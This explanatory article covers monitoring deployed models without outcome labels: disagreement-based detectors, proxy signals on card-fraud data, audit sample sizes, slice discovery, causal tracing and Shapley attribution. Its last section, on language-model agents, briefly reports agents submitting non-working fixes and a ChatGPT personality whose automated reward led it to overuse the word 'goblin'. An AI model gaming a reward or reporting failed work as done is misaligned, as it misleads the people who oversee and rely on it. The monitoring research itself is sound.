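*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M, which is designed to detect harmful changes in the inputs and ignore harmless ones. It relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. These models mostly give the same answers on familiar inputs, but they disagree more on unfamiliar ones because the training data constrains them less there.

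1. **Train.** The operator trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input, rather than a single score. The average over this range determines the model's actual answer.
2. **Calibrate.** The operator draws a random batch of m inputs from data that resembles the training data but wasn't used in training. D3M samples 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the plausible scores and calculates how often each set differs from the model's actual answers. It keeps only the highest disagreement rate, φ. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how high φ normally gets.
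3. **Deploy.** The operator collects m new inputs without labels and calculates φ in the same way. If it reaches a level that only a share α of the calibration batches reached, D3M raises an alarm.

For example, suppose α is 10% and 900 of the 1,000 calibration batches had a φ below 12%. A new batch with a φ of 15% would then raise an alarm. The operator doesn't need to keep the training data for this, which helps when that data consists of medical records. A similar earlier method, Detectron, needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

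The paper proves two guarantees for an idealised version that makes yes-or-no predictions:

- If the change is harmless, the chance of a false alarm is at most α plus a small term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.
- If the change is harmful, the chance of detecting it can be made high with enough new inputs, and a more harmful change needs fewer of them.

The second guarantee also requires the highest disagreement among well-fitting models to be greater on the new inputs than on the old ones. When it isn't, which can happen if the original model was badly trained, the chance of detection is no better than roughly the false alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects.

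The proofs also define harm in terms of disagreement. A change counts as harmful if some model that fits the training data well disagrees more with the deployed model on the new inputs. To connect this with a real rise in errors, the paper assumes that the correct answer for any given input hasn't changed, which excludes concept drift. A D3M alarm is therefore evidence that the model is working on inputs its training data didn't cover well, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the correct answers have stayed the same.

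Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which the model was known to do worse on the new data. The table shows how often D3M detected the change at different batch sizes, and the best result among seven other methods with batches of 50.

| New data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | D3M, 200 inputs | Best other method, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% | 98% |
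| Newly collected everyday photos | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% |

With 200 inputs, D3M detected almost everything. With smaller batches it was often worse than the best alternative, and its results varied a lot between runs. On the heart disease data with 50 inputs, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points.

These detection rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which the false alarm rate on unchanged data stayed below 10%, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. They also chose the settings partly by how well those settings detected the known failures, which an operator watching for an unknown failure can't do.

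The hospital data covered more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicted death within 14 days. When trained on data from before 2018 and applied to later half-years up to 2021, the model performed almost as well, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with other methods. This is the paper's most useful result, because monitors that react to any change in the inputs often raise unnecessary alarms. The detection test was much easier, because the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then given growing shares of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Every method, including D3M, detected this change.

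The shop would need an α much lower than 10%. At 10%, with batches of 200 payments, it would run 2.5 tests a day and get a false alarm every four days on average. To match the control chart's 450 days between false alarms, it would need an α of about 1 in 1,125, which is too small to measure with 1,000 calibration batches. The shop would also need a neural network, or another model trainable in a similar way, so it couldn't simply add D3M to a set of decision trees.

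### An experiment with card payments

Solozobov tested three kinds of proxy signal (scores, inputs and confidence) on a public dataset of 590,540 online card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The data covered 182 days, divided into six 30-day windows. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first window, which also served as the baseline. He then altered the other five windows in three ways, making larger changes in each successive window, and combined the proxy signals into a single score.

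| Change | Windows in which the proxies detected it | Model's F1 in the last window |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.142 |
| Random noise in three inputs (covariate shift) | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise plus altered fraud labels (mixed) | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Altered fraud labels only (concept drift) | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The proxies detected the least harmful change every time but never detected the most harmful one. In the first altered window, the noise hadn't even reduced F1, which was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. F1 combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its fraud warnings that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

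The zero in the last row was inevitable because Solozobov relabelled frauds as legitimate payments without changing the inputs, so the proxies received the same numbers as in the unaltered data. The relabelling also cut the fraud rate in the last window to 0.2%, which caused a prior shift as well as concept drift. The prior shift explains much of the fall in F1, because hardly any frauds were left to catch.

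The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a change counted as detected if the combined score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same window without the change, and no operator has an unaltered copy of the same month to compare with. Even without an added change, the combined score fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five windows, mainly because it also includes the age and completeness of the labels. Solozobov set the weights of the proxy signals by judgement and didn't test other weights.

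The model was also very weak, with a baseline F1 of 0.133. If a model with that F1 caught half of all frauds, about 92% of its warnings would be false. Solozobov chose a simple model on purpose, and its weakness probably matters little for detecting noise, because the strongest signal came directly from the inputs. But the experiment can't show how well a good model's confidence would work as a proxy.

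### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

No cleverer method could have detected the relabelling. The proof takes four steps:

1. Imagine two versions of the same month at the shop, with the same distribution of payments, P(X). In the good version, 5 of the 400 lowest-scoring payments each day are fraud. In the bad version, 10 are.
2. The model calculates its scores from the inputs alone, so the scores and decisions also have the same distribution in both versions.
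3. A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs therefore has the same chance of receiving any given set of data in either version.
4. It follows that the monitor has the same chance of raising an alarm in both.

If the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm in the good month, it has a 5% chance of detecting the failure in the bad one. More data doesn't help, because step 3 is true for a year of payments as well as for a day. A second model doesn't help either, because its answers also depend only on the inputs.

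The proof applies only when the change is confined to P(Y|X), but real concept drift often changes the inputs too. A new group of thieves may prefer certain products or shop at night, and an input monitor might detect that. Solozobov mentions detectors that count how many cases lie close to the model's decision boundary, assuming that a change in P(Y|X) will usually change that number. This is reasonable for many accidental changes but a poor assumption for fraud, because thieves have an incentive to make their payments look like those of ordinary customers.

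The proof also does not cover complaints and overrides, which depend partly on whether the decision was wrong and so contain some information about Y.

### Auditing a small sample

The most direct solution is to obtain some outcomes early. The shop can choose payments at random and ask the cardholders whether they made them, instead of waiting for disputes. Unlike a proxy, a random sample of true outcomes can reveal concept drift even when the inputs haven't changed. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* uses the accuracy measured on a labelled random sample as the standard for its label-free method.

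The sample has to be surprisingly large. To distinguish a baseline error rate p₀ from a higher rate p₁, the shop needs about

n = (z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where z₁ sets the chance of a false alarm and z₂ the chance of detecting a real rise. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. To tell 4% from 5%, the shop therefore needs

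n = (1.645 × 0.196 + 0.842 × 0.218)² / 0.01² ≈ 2,560 payments

That is 43 payments a day for 60 days. At five minutes per check, the work would take about three and a half hours a day, and the answer would come no sooner than the first ordinary labels. To get it in 20 days, the shop would have to check 128 payments a day.

Larger failures are much easier to find. Distinguishing 4% from 8% takes only about 190 payments, or less than five days of checks at 43 a day. These figures are for a single test after all the payments have been audited. If the shop feeds the audited payments into its CUSUM and checks continuously, a rise to 5% takes about three months to detect, but a jump to 10% takes about ten days. A small daily audit is therefore a good safeguard against a severe failure that the proxies miss, but it is too slow for finding a rise of one percentage point.

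If the shop checks a larger share of the payments with higher risk scores and weights the results accordingly, it needs about a third fewer checks for the same precision. More than half of the checks should still go to the lowest-scoring payments, because a successful imitation of an ordinary customer would get a low score.

Some methods are meant to work with far fewer labels. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) estimates a model's performance from as few as 10 labels by making assumptions about how each class's scores are distributed. This can work well when the assumptions hold. But ten random payments from the shop contain an average of 0.4 errors before the failure and 0.5 after it, so almost all of the information must come from the assumptions.

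Audits also have errors. If cardholders fail to recognise 1% of their legitimate payments, a true error rate of 4% can look like almost 5%. The shop should therefore compare each audit with earlier audits rather than with the 4% it calculated from disputes.

### How monitoring practice deals with missing labels

Few monitoring approaches in practical use deal with missing or late outcome labels. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 of the 94 sources report this challenge, and only eight offer an approach that addresses any part of it. Those approaches mostly use proxies, whose reliability the review lists as an open problem. Changes in inputs and model outputs are among the most frequently monitored properties, but only two sources monitor concept drift.

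The review behind these numbers excluded methods that had been tested only on benchmarks and had no link to practitioners or real deployments. Research on the subject is more extensive than the numbers suggest. Solozobov counts more than 500 papers on drift detection, over a hundred of them on methods without labels. Few methods, however, have been shown to work in production. PRODEM, which was developed on Mastercard data, comes closer. It learns to predict a fraud model's decline from proxy signals. Solozobov objects that the data is private, that the monthly estimates are too coarse for daily decisions, and that nobody has established how reliable the proxies are.

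Naveed and colleagues recommend checking proxies against outcomes once these arrive, using both cases the monitor flagged and cases it didn't. The shop can do this with its existing records if it stores each day's confidence-based estimate and compares it with the actual error rate, known 60 days later. Suppose the estimate for 2 March was 4%, and labels for that week show an error rate of 5%. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the scores have lost their calibration, and the shop should also distrust every estimate made since then.

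## Finding which decisions fail and why

A CUSUM alarm shows that the shop's model now makes about 25 errors a day instead of 20, but not which payments it gets wrong. Very different events can cause that rise, and the right fix for one can be useless or harmful for another.

### The same rise from three different events

| What happens | Rise from the mix of payments | Rise from worse decisions | Sensible remedy |
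|---|---|---|---|
| Every kind of payment gets one percentage point worse | 0 | 1 point, spread over all groups | Undo a change that affects everything, or retrain |
| A card issuer with 5% of traffic goes from 4% wrong to 24%, and the rest stay at 4% | 0 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, all from one slice | Repair that issuer's data, or have staff check its payments |
| Foreign payments grow from 10% to 20% of traffic, with 13% of them wrong throughout and 3% of domestic ones | −0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 13 = 1 point | 0 | Check more foreign payments by hand, or collect more foreign data and improve the model on them |

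To fill in the two middle columns, the analyst divides the payments into groups. Write w for a group's share of all payments and e for its error rate, and mark the new period with a prime. Then

new error rate − old error rate = Σ (w′ − w) e + Σ w′ (e′ − e)

The first sum is the rise that would have occurred if only the shares had changed. The second is the rise from groups whose decisions got worse. The general form of this split is usually called the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition (*Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, 2025). *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same split to a model's errors. With an unchanged model, the first sum measures the effect of covariate shift and the second measures the effect of a change in P(Y|X). For the shop, the second sum also includes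 any harm done by a new model version.

The first sum needs no new outcome labels, because it combines the old error rates with the current shares. The shop can therefore calculate it on the same day.

The result depends on how the analyst groups the decisions. Grouping payments by hour of the day instead of by country means that growth in foreign payments makes the model look one point worse at every hour. The analyst should therefore conclude that every decision got worse only after trying other groupings and finding none that concentrates the rise in particular groups.

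The formula also involves an arbitrary choice. It multiplies the change in shares by the old error rates, but it could just as well use the new ones, and sometimes that reverses the conclusion. Suppose the foreign share doubles from 10% to 20%, domestic errors go from 4.2% to 4.6%, and foreign errors go from 2.2% to 6.6%. The overall rate again rises from 4% to 5%. At the old error rates, the extra foreign payments lowered the overall rate by 0.2 points, because foreign payments used to have the lower error rate. At the new error rates, they raised it by 0.2 points.

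Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals when comparing the death rates of men and women in intensive care. They calculated the split both ways for 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets. With the most complex model, this happened in 76, though only 19 of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. They advise analysts to report both versions. If the two versions agree for the shop, the choice doesn't matter, and if they don't, the analyst should look at the groups' error rates directly instead of relying on either total.

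Retraining a model on everything, the usual response, can worsen its performance for subgroups where it was working. Singh and colleagues trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7% lower. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the worst-hit subgroup, and only for demographic variables, raised the AUC to 0.748. This overall advantage is modest, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. But the general retraining also badly hurt one subgroup, where its AUC was 0.418, worse than guessing. The targeted update had an AUC of 0.664 there, although both figures are very uncertain.

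### Watching slices that already have names

Suppose the shop sorts its payments by ten features, such as card issuer, hour and product type, and each feature has 20 equally common values. That makes 200 slices of 25 payments a day, and each payment belongs to ten of them. At the baseline error rate, each slice averages one error a day.

Any single slice will have five errors in one day by chance only about once a year. But the shop is watching 200 slices, so an alarm set at five errors would go off falsely about once every two days, and staff would soon ignore it. With the alarm set at eight errors, all 200 slices together would produce fewer than one false alarm in three years.

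With the higher threshold, the alarm comes after about four days of labels instead of one or two, because the failing issuer now averages six errors a day and reaches eight on about one day in four. That is still faster than the eight days the CUSUM takes on the shop's total, because the other 475 payments a day no longer add their chance errors to the count.

This works only for severe failures. If the issuer's error rate had merely doubled to 8%, its errors would reach eight in a day about once in five years. To detect smaller failures, the shop has to add up errors over more days. Over sixty days, a slice with an 8% error rate has about 120 errors instead of the usual 60, and chance typically moves that usual count by only about 8. An excess of 60 errors is therefore too large to plausibly be due to chance, even when the shop is checking 200 slices.

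Several slices often trigger alarms together because they share payments. If most of the issuer's customers are Spanish, the slice for Spanish cards gets worse too. The analyst can remove the issuer's payments and recalculate. If the rate for the remaining Spanish cards is back at 4%, the problem in the Spanish slice came from the issuer's payments.

### Searching for slices that nobody has named

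A failure may affect only a combination of features, such as new accounts that order at night. The ten features above form 45 pairs, each with 400 combinations of values, which gives 18,000 slices defined by two features. There are another 960,000 slices defined by three features, so a dashboard can't show them all.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) traces the automatic search for such groups to 2018 work by Chung and colleagues, whose tool, Slice Finder, used recorded features. Later tools made the search faster. According to *VISLIX* (2025), SliceLine and DivExplorer use frequent itemset mining, a family of algorithms that find combinations that often occur together. These algorithms can rule out many combinations without checking them, because a narrower slice can't contain more decisions than the broader one it belongs to. If only 40 payments came from new accounts in two months, and the analyst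 wants slices of at least 100, the search can skip every combination that includes new accounts.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar shortcut for performance. For each slice, the method calculates the worst AUC that any narrower version could have. If that AUC isn't bad enough for the list of worst slices, the search skips all the narrower versions. The method can also rank a slice lower when a broader slice containing it is nearly as bad, so that the list doesn't fill up with variants of the same failure. Another adjustment favours slices in which both outcomes are reasonably common, since an AUC based on two frauds and 300 honest payments can be extreme by chance.

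These searches suit the shop's log, which consists of named fields. Photographs and free text have few such fields, so researchers turned to clustering. The best-known example, Domino (2022), converts each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar numbers. It then groups images that look alike and that the model got wrong in similar ways, and retrieves a short text that fits each group.

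*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on four image datasets with known failing groups, such as land birds photographed in front of water. For each known group, it took the discovered slice that matched the group best and measured the fraction of that slice's ten most typical members that belonged to the group, so a perfect score is 1. All the methods in the table were tested on the same kind of model.

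| Dataset | Simple clustering (k-means) | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE does well because it requires a model that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then bases its answer only on those. The method groups wrong answers by the concepts that led to them. In the digit dataset, it found that the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2, a fault nobody had planted. An operator with an ordinary model would have to train a second model of this kind, with a full list of concepts, before using the method.

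The scores also overstate how well all the methods would work in practice. The researchers knew the failing groups, so they could pick the best match from up to 20 discovered slices, whereas an operator would have to investigate all of them. The scores also rely on ten typical members of each slice, which can belong to the known group even when most of the slice does not. On the bird photographs, Domino scored 0.72, but only 17% of all the images in its matched slices belonged to the known group, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE.

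Another recent approach uses a language model to suggest what might go wrong, then checks the suggestions against the data. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to object detection, with suggestions such as "bicycle at night". A second model estimates how well each image fits a suggestion, and the method keeps the suggestion if errors become more common as the fit improves. On slices defined by experts, GH-ESD scored 0.73 on the same ten-member measure, against 0.63 for the best older method. This test was easier than searching a real log, because the researchers had replaced every error outside the expert-defined slices with the correct answer, which removed the many chance errors that mislead a search in a real log.

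Evidence is mixed on whether automatic methods can find failure patterns in language models. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, sorted maths problems by school standard and looked for standards on which a model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such standards, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. They tested whether automatic methods could recover these known patterns. One method that prompted a language model to describe the failures came close, but an established clustering method did not. *ProbeLLM* (2026) is meant to improve on plain clustering by grouping failures by how the model fails instead of by the question's topic. It also pairs failures at the edge of a group with similar questions that the model got right, which should make the description of the group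 more precise.

### Confirming a slice on fresh decisions

Any search that tries thousands of slices will find some with high error rates, even if the model has no systematic failure. The shop has 18,000 two-feature slices, and over sixty days an average one has 75 payments and three errors. By chance alone, the worst slice will typically have about 12 errors, an error rate of 16%. People will probably also find a convincing explanation for it, because they can explain almost any combination of features once they have seen it at the top of a list.

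The solution is to search in one set of decisions and check the result in another. If the slice's high error rate was due to chance, it should have about three errors in its next 75 payments, compared with about 12 if its error rate really is 16%. If the shop confirms the slice only when those payments contain at least eight errors, it will confirm a chance result about 1% of the time and a real one about 90% of the time.

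The shop can split its existing log at random, search one half for patterns and check them on the other, which is quicker than waiting for new payments to be labelled. The split should be by card, not by payment. If a thief used one card for eight purchases and four land in each half, the second half will seem to confirm a pattern that comes from a single thief.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested how much such checks matter. Their method, JANUS, compares each candidate slice with decoys made by shuffling which examples belong to the slice. It keeps slices whose error rates stand out from those of the decoys, then requires a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction on held-out examples. They first tried it on 160 questions about linked tables, making some of the questions hard by requiring several lookups. Claude Haiku 4.5 got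 65% of the hard questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six slices, but five were variants of the same difficulty, so the number of confirmed slices can overstate the number of separate faults.

On samples from each of two public benchmarks, SliceLine returned groups with high error rates, while JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested. Standard statistical tests gave the same result as JANUS. One of these tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the properties by strength of evidence and requires stronger evidence when there are more properties to test.

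To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. For the benchmark with the most candidate slices, the table shows how often each method still reported at least one.

| Method | Before the held-out check | After it |
|---|---|---|
| JANUS | 23.0% | 8.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The held-out check removed about two thirds of the false reports for both methods. The decoys had no advantage over the standard procedure, which is simpler and comes with most statistical software, so the shop should probably use the standard procedure.

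A slice that fails the check may still have a real problem. In simulations with samples of this size, 110 to 160 examples, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It reached 80% only when the difference was at least 36 points. The shop has far more data. Half of its issuer's payments over sixty days is 750 payments, with about 180 errors instead of 30, so the check is unlikely to miss that failure. But a slice with two payments a day, like the benchmarks, has too little data for the check to reliably detect anything but a large difference.

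### Tracing the cause

Knowing that one issuer's payments fail doesn't explain why. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources and found that tools largely automate the detection of problems, while people still do much of the investigation. None of the sources covers the whole production system, which makes it hard to trace a fault from one team's part of the system to another's.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping how the quantities in a system affect one another, then using the map to trace a shift back to its source. When a quantity has changed, the investigator checks its inputs. If they have changed too, the investigator moves upstream. If they haven't, the fault lies in the step that produces the quantity, or in something missing from the map. The investigator looks first for the responsible subsystem,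 then for the component within it, and finally considers whether a change in the outside world explains the shift instead. The paper gives only an invented example and no evaluation, but checking for internal faults first is sensible, because reverting a single change may repair one without any retraining.

Suppose the issuer's failure began on 9 March. The first labels for that day's decisions arrive on 8 May, and the slice alarm sounds a few days later.

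The first step is **dating the onset** of the failure. The analyst plots errors by decision date and looks for the day that best divides the good period from the bad one. In the issuer's slice, where errors jump from one a day to six, this method finds the exact day nearly nine times out of ten. In the shop's total, where errors go from 20 a day to 25, it is typically off by two or three days, so it helps to find the slice before dating the failure. A clear date only proves that later events were not the cause.

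**The change history** lists possible causes of the failure. It should include model releases, pipeline updates, and changes to thresholds and prompts, along with changes outside the software, such as a supplier's new file format or a new instruction to staff. On 9 March, the shop began sending a fifth of its payments to a new model version. The timing is weak evidence against the new version, because changes often coincide with the onset of a failure by chance. If the shop makes three changes a week at random times, there is about a one in three chance that at least one falls on any given day. If the onset is uncertain by three days either way, an average of three changes will fall within that window even if none of them caused the failure.

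The real cause may also be missing from the list of changes, for example when thieves start using a new method. Or it may be on the list but dated well before the failures began. A release can do no harm until a stored copy of old data expires a week later.

**Splitting by version and route** is a stronger test, because the old and new versions ran on the same days and were exposed to the same fraud. If the new version gets 24% of the issuer's payments wrong and the old one still gets 4% wrong, the release or something that shipped with it caused the failure. This holds only if the shop assigned payments to versions at random. If the new version handled only the mobile app, the fault could lie in the app. Routes need the same comparison because a fault can affect only some servers, as happened with Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. In this example, both versions get 24% wrong on every route,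 so the release did not cause the failure, despite its date.

**Replaying old inputs** separates changes in the system from changes in what reaches it. The shop can do it in several ways:

| What the shop replays | If the result is different | If the result is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stored model inputs from February, through today's model | The model, its settings or the threshold changed | None of these changed in a way that matters for those payments |
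| Raw requests from February, through today's data pipeline | The pipeline changed | The pipeline treats old requests as before |
| Failing payments from March, through the previous model version | Far fewer errors mean that the previous version would have avoided the failure | The version is not the cause |

A difference proves that something changed, but the analyst still has to check that the changed decisions are wrong. The replay must also use every value as it stood at the time, such as the age of the customer's account on the day of the payment.

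Nothing differs at the shop. The analyst then compares the raw requests from before and after 9 March and finds that the payment supplier stopped sending the card's country for this one issuer. The pipeline has always filled a blank country with the delivery country, which did little harm while blanks were rare. Now it records the issuer's stolen foreign cards as local whenever the delivery address is local.

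**Undoing one change at a time** tests that suspicion. The shop can work out each card's country from the card number, put it back into the failing payments, and score them again. Because the shop already knows the outcomes of the payments it approved, it can immediately count how many of the frauds the model would have blocked, and how many honest customers it would have blocked with them. The main gap is in payments that the model blocked in March but would approve with the country restored, because the shop never learned whether those were fraudulent.

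A live test takes longer but includes everything a replay leaves out, such as the reactions of thieves. Suppose the shop restores the country for a random half of the issuer's payments. After ten days, each half has about 125 payments, and once the labels arrive, the repaired half should show about 5 errors and the other half about 30. That difference would be convincing, but the test would allow about 25 extra errors and take another 60 days of waiting. Because the replay result is so direct, the shop would do better to repair all the payments immediately.

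Undoing a change for everyone and watching the error rate gives weaker evidence than undoing it for a random half. Operators tend to act after an especially bad day, and the next day is usually better whatever they do. If the true error rate is 5% and the shop rolls back its model after a day with 34 errors, it should expect about 25 the next day even if the rollback achieved nothing. Fraud also comes in waves that end by themselves. Comparing the two halves protects against mistaking either kind of improvement for an effect of the rollback, because the half that keeps the change improves for the same reasons.

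Undoing changes one at a time can also mislead when two of them matter. The shop's failure needed both the supplier's missing field and the pipeline's rule for blanks, so reversing either one would have fixed it, and each team could fairly blame the other. It is worse when two faults are each enough to cause the errors, because undoing one changes nothing and the investigator may wrongly rule it out. When the losses are serious, the operator should reverse all recent changes at once, then use replays to find out which was responsible.

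### Attributing a decline to parts of the data

The shop's case had one cause, but often several things change together, and the operator wants to know how much each contributed. Suppose the foreign share of payments doubles from 10% to 20% while the error rate on foreign payments rises from 13% to 23%. The error rate on domestic payments stays at 3%. The overall error rate then rises from 4% to 7%.

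If only the mix or only the foreign error rate had changed, the overall rate would be 5%, an increase of one point. Together the changes add three points, because the model now does worse on a group that has also grown. An analyst who starts with the mix would attribute one point to the mix and two to the foreign error rate, while one who starts with the error rate would attribute two points to the mix and one to the error rate.

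Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on dividing the gains of a cooperative game, settle this by averaging over all possible orders. Here each change gets 1.5 points. In general, the contribution of factor d out of n is

φ(d) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S and d) − V(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in the set, and V(S) is the change in performance when only the factors in S have changed. The contributions always add up to the total change.

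Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use this in *Why did the Model Fail?* to attribute a model's decline to changes in separate parts of the data, such as patients' ages or the link between age and blood pressure. V(S) is hard to calculate because nobody has data in which only the ages changed. They approximate such data by reweighting the old data. If patients over 80 are three times as common as before, each old record of such a patient counts three times. They estimate the weights by training classifiers to tell old records from new ones.

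The results depend on three assumptions:

- The analyst knows which variables influence which, and has recorded all of them.
- Each influence can change independently of the others.
- Every kind of case in the new data also occurred in the old data. If the shop starts selling to Brazil, it has no old Brazilian payments to reweight.

A causal map is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model's error rises by the same amount whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. The correct attribution differs between the two cases, and in general no amount of ordinary data can show which one applies.

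Their main real-world test used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing many older patients to create a known problem, and applied it to 250 patients in the South. The Brier score got worse by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. Retraining with more older patients reduced the performance decline by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients or on both regions combined.

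So the method pointed to a useful repair, but the test can't show whether 29.5% was correct. The researchers planted the age problem, but nobody knows its true share of the decline. Averaging over orders can also hide disagreement between them. In the earlier example, extra foreign payments lowered the error rate by 0.2 points or raised it by 0.2, depending on the order. Their Shapley value is therefore zero, which suggests the mix didn't matter. Quintero and colleagues criticise the averaging for this reason.

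Later work relaxes some of the requirements or applies the method to harder data. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that outlines brain lesions in scans of 53 patients. When a different expert's outlines were used as the standard, differences in how experts draw accounted for an average of 7.4 points of the change in score, compared with 1.6 for differences in the images. When the scans came from another hospital, the images contributed 6.5 points and the experts 2.6. The larger contribution came from the expected source both times, but the standard deviations were larger than the averages, so a single attribution from such a small dataset is not a sound basis for a decision such as buying a new scanner.

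*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a causal map. It explains changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's approval rate, by changes in the size of subgroups such as "employed people who earn under $50,000". It also reports how much of the change it can't explain. It needs no outcome labels, so the shop could use it on the first day of a rise in blocked payments. It explains what the model is doing differently, but not whether those decisions are wrong.

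Singh and colleagues also avoid the causal map, and they combine attribution with a search for slices. Their method uses part of the data to find the subgroup that a shift seems to have hurt most, then uses the rest to test whether the harm exceeds a preset limit. If it does, the method tests which variables could explain the harm. They tried this on a model that predicts hospital readmissions. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients.

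Of the 27 variables, the number of emergency visits best explained the harm. It appeared both as a change in the inputs and as a change in what those inputs implied about the outcome, which can happen when two places define a variable differently. To find the fault, the researchers had to read the extraction code, which showed that the hospitals had extracted the number differently. After they corrected this, the change in inputs no longer caused a statistically significant drop in any subgroup.

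## Using session records to detect decline in language models and agents

Suppose the shop also runs an assistant, built on another company's language model, that answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. Its session records are harder to test than the log of the shop's payment model, whose answers turn out to be right or wrong.

A request to a language model rarely has a single right answer. A customer with a late parcel could get a tracking link, a refund or a question about the address, and any of these might be fine. If staff later reverse a refund, the reversal works as an outcome label, but most replies never get one.

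Language models also usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce replies of different quality. Replaying one old session therefore proves little, and the shop has to compare success rates over many sessions. It would need about 2,300 separate tasks for each version to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 77%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.

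Finally, the provider can change the system without telling the shop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions users who found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was handing more tasks than they expected to a cheaper model. This was visible only in the detailed logs. The shop should record which model answered each call and run a fixed set of test tasks every day to compare results across dates.

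### Signals in the behaviour of users and agents

When operators have no outcome labels, they look at how users react. *TRACE* (2026) lists explicit signs of dissatisfaction, such as a thumbs-down or an abandoned session, and implicit ones, such as repetition and negative wording. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, separates users' corrections, rejections and failure reports from interruptions. In one example, a user asked for an edit to a README file, stopped the agent when it started running installation commands, and repeated the request word for word.

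Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, measured how well repeated requests indicate failure. They studied 8,537 turns, each a request and its response, from a business-analysis agent that their team operates. Users repeated their request after 51.5% of the turns in which the agent failed to deliver an answer, compared with 12.6% of the others. Because only 3.6% of turns failed, about seven in eight repeats followed a turn that did deliver an answer (though perhaps a poor one). If the failure rate doubled, the overall repeat rate would rise only from 14.0% to 15.4%.

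Some signals are misleading. In the same data, users were more likely to return within seven days after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), apparently because many came back to redo the task. An operator who used the return rate to measure satisfaction would have scored failures higher than successes.

An analyst can also count the agent's own actions, such as how often it retries a step or how many files it reads for each one it edits. These counts need a baseline too. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports behavioural warning signs, such as departing from a plan or going back and forth between actions, in 86% of ordinary runs on one set of coding tasks and 78% on another. An alarm for any such sign would go off in most runs. Some failures give no explicit sign. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), seven of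 the 47 failed runs had no explicit failure signal after the agent's first edit, and the agent usually just submitted a fix that didn't work.

Word counts can expose a systematic fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A single mention looked harmless. When OpenAI later compared subsets of responses, it found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word. The cause was an automated reward used to train that personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. The pattern then spread to answers without the personality.

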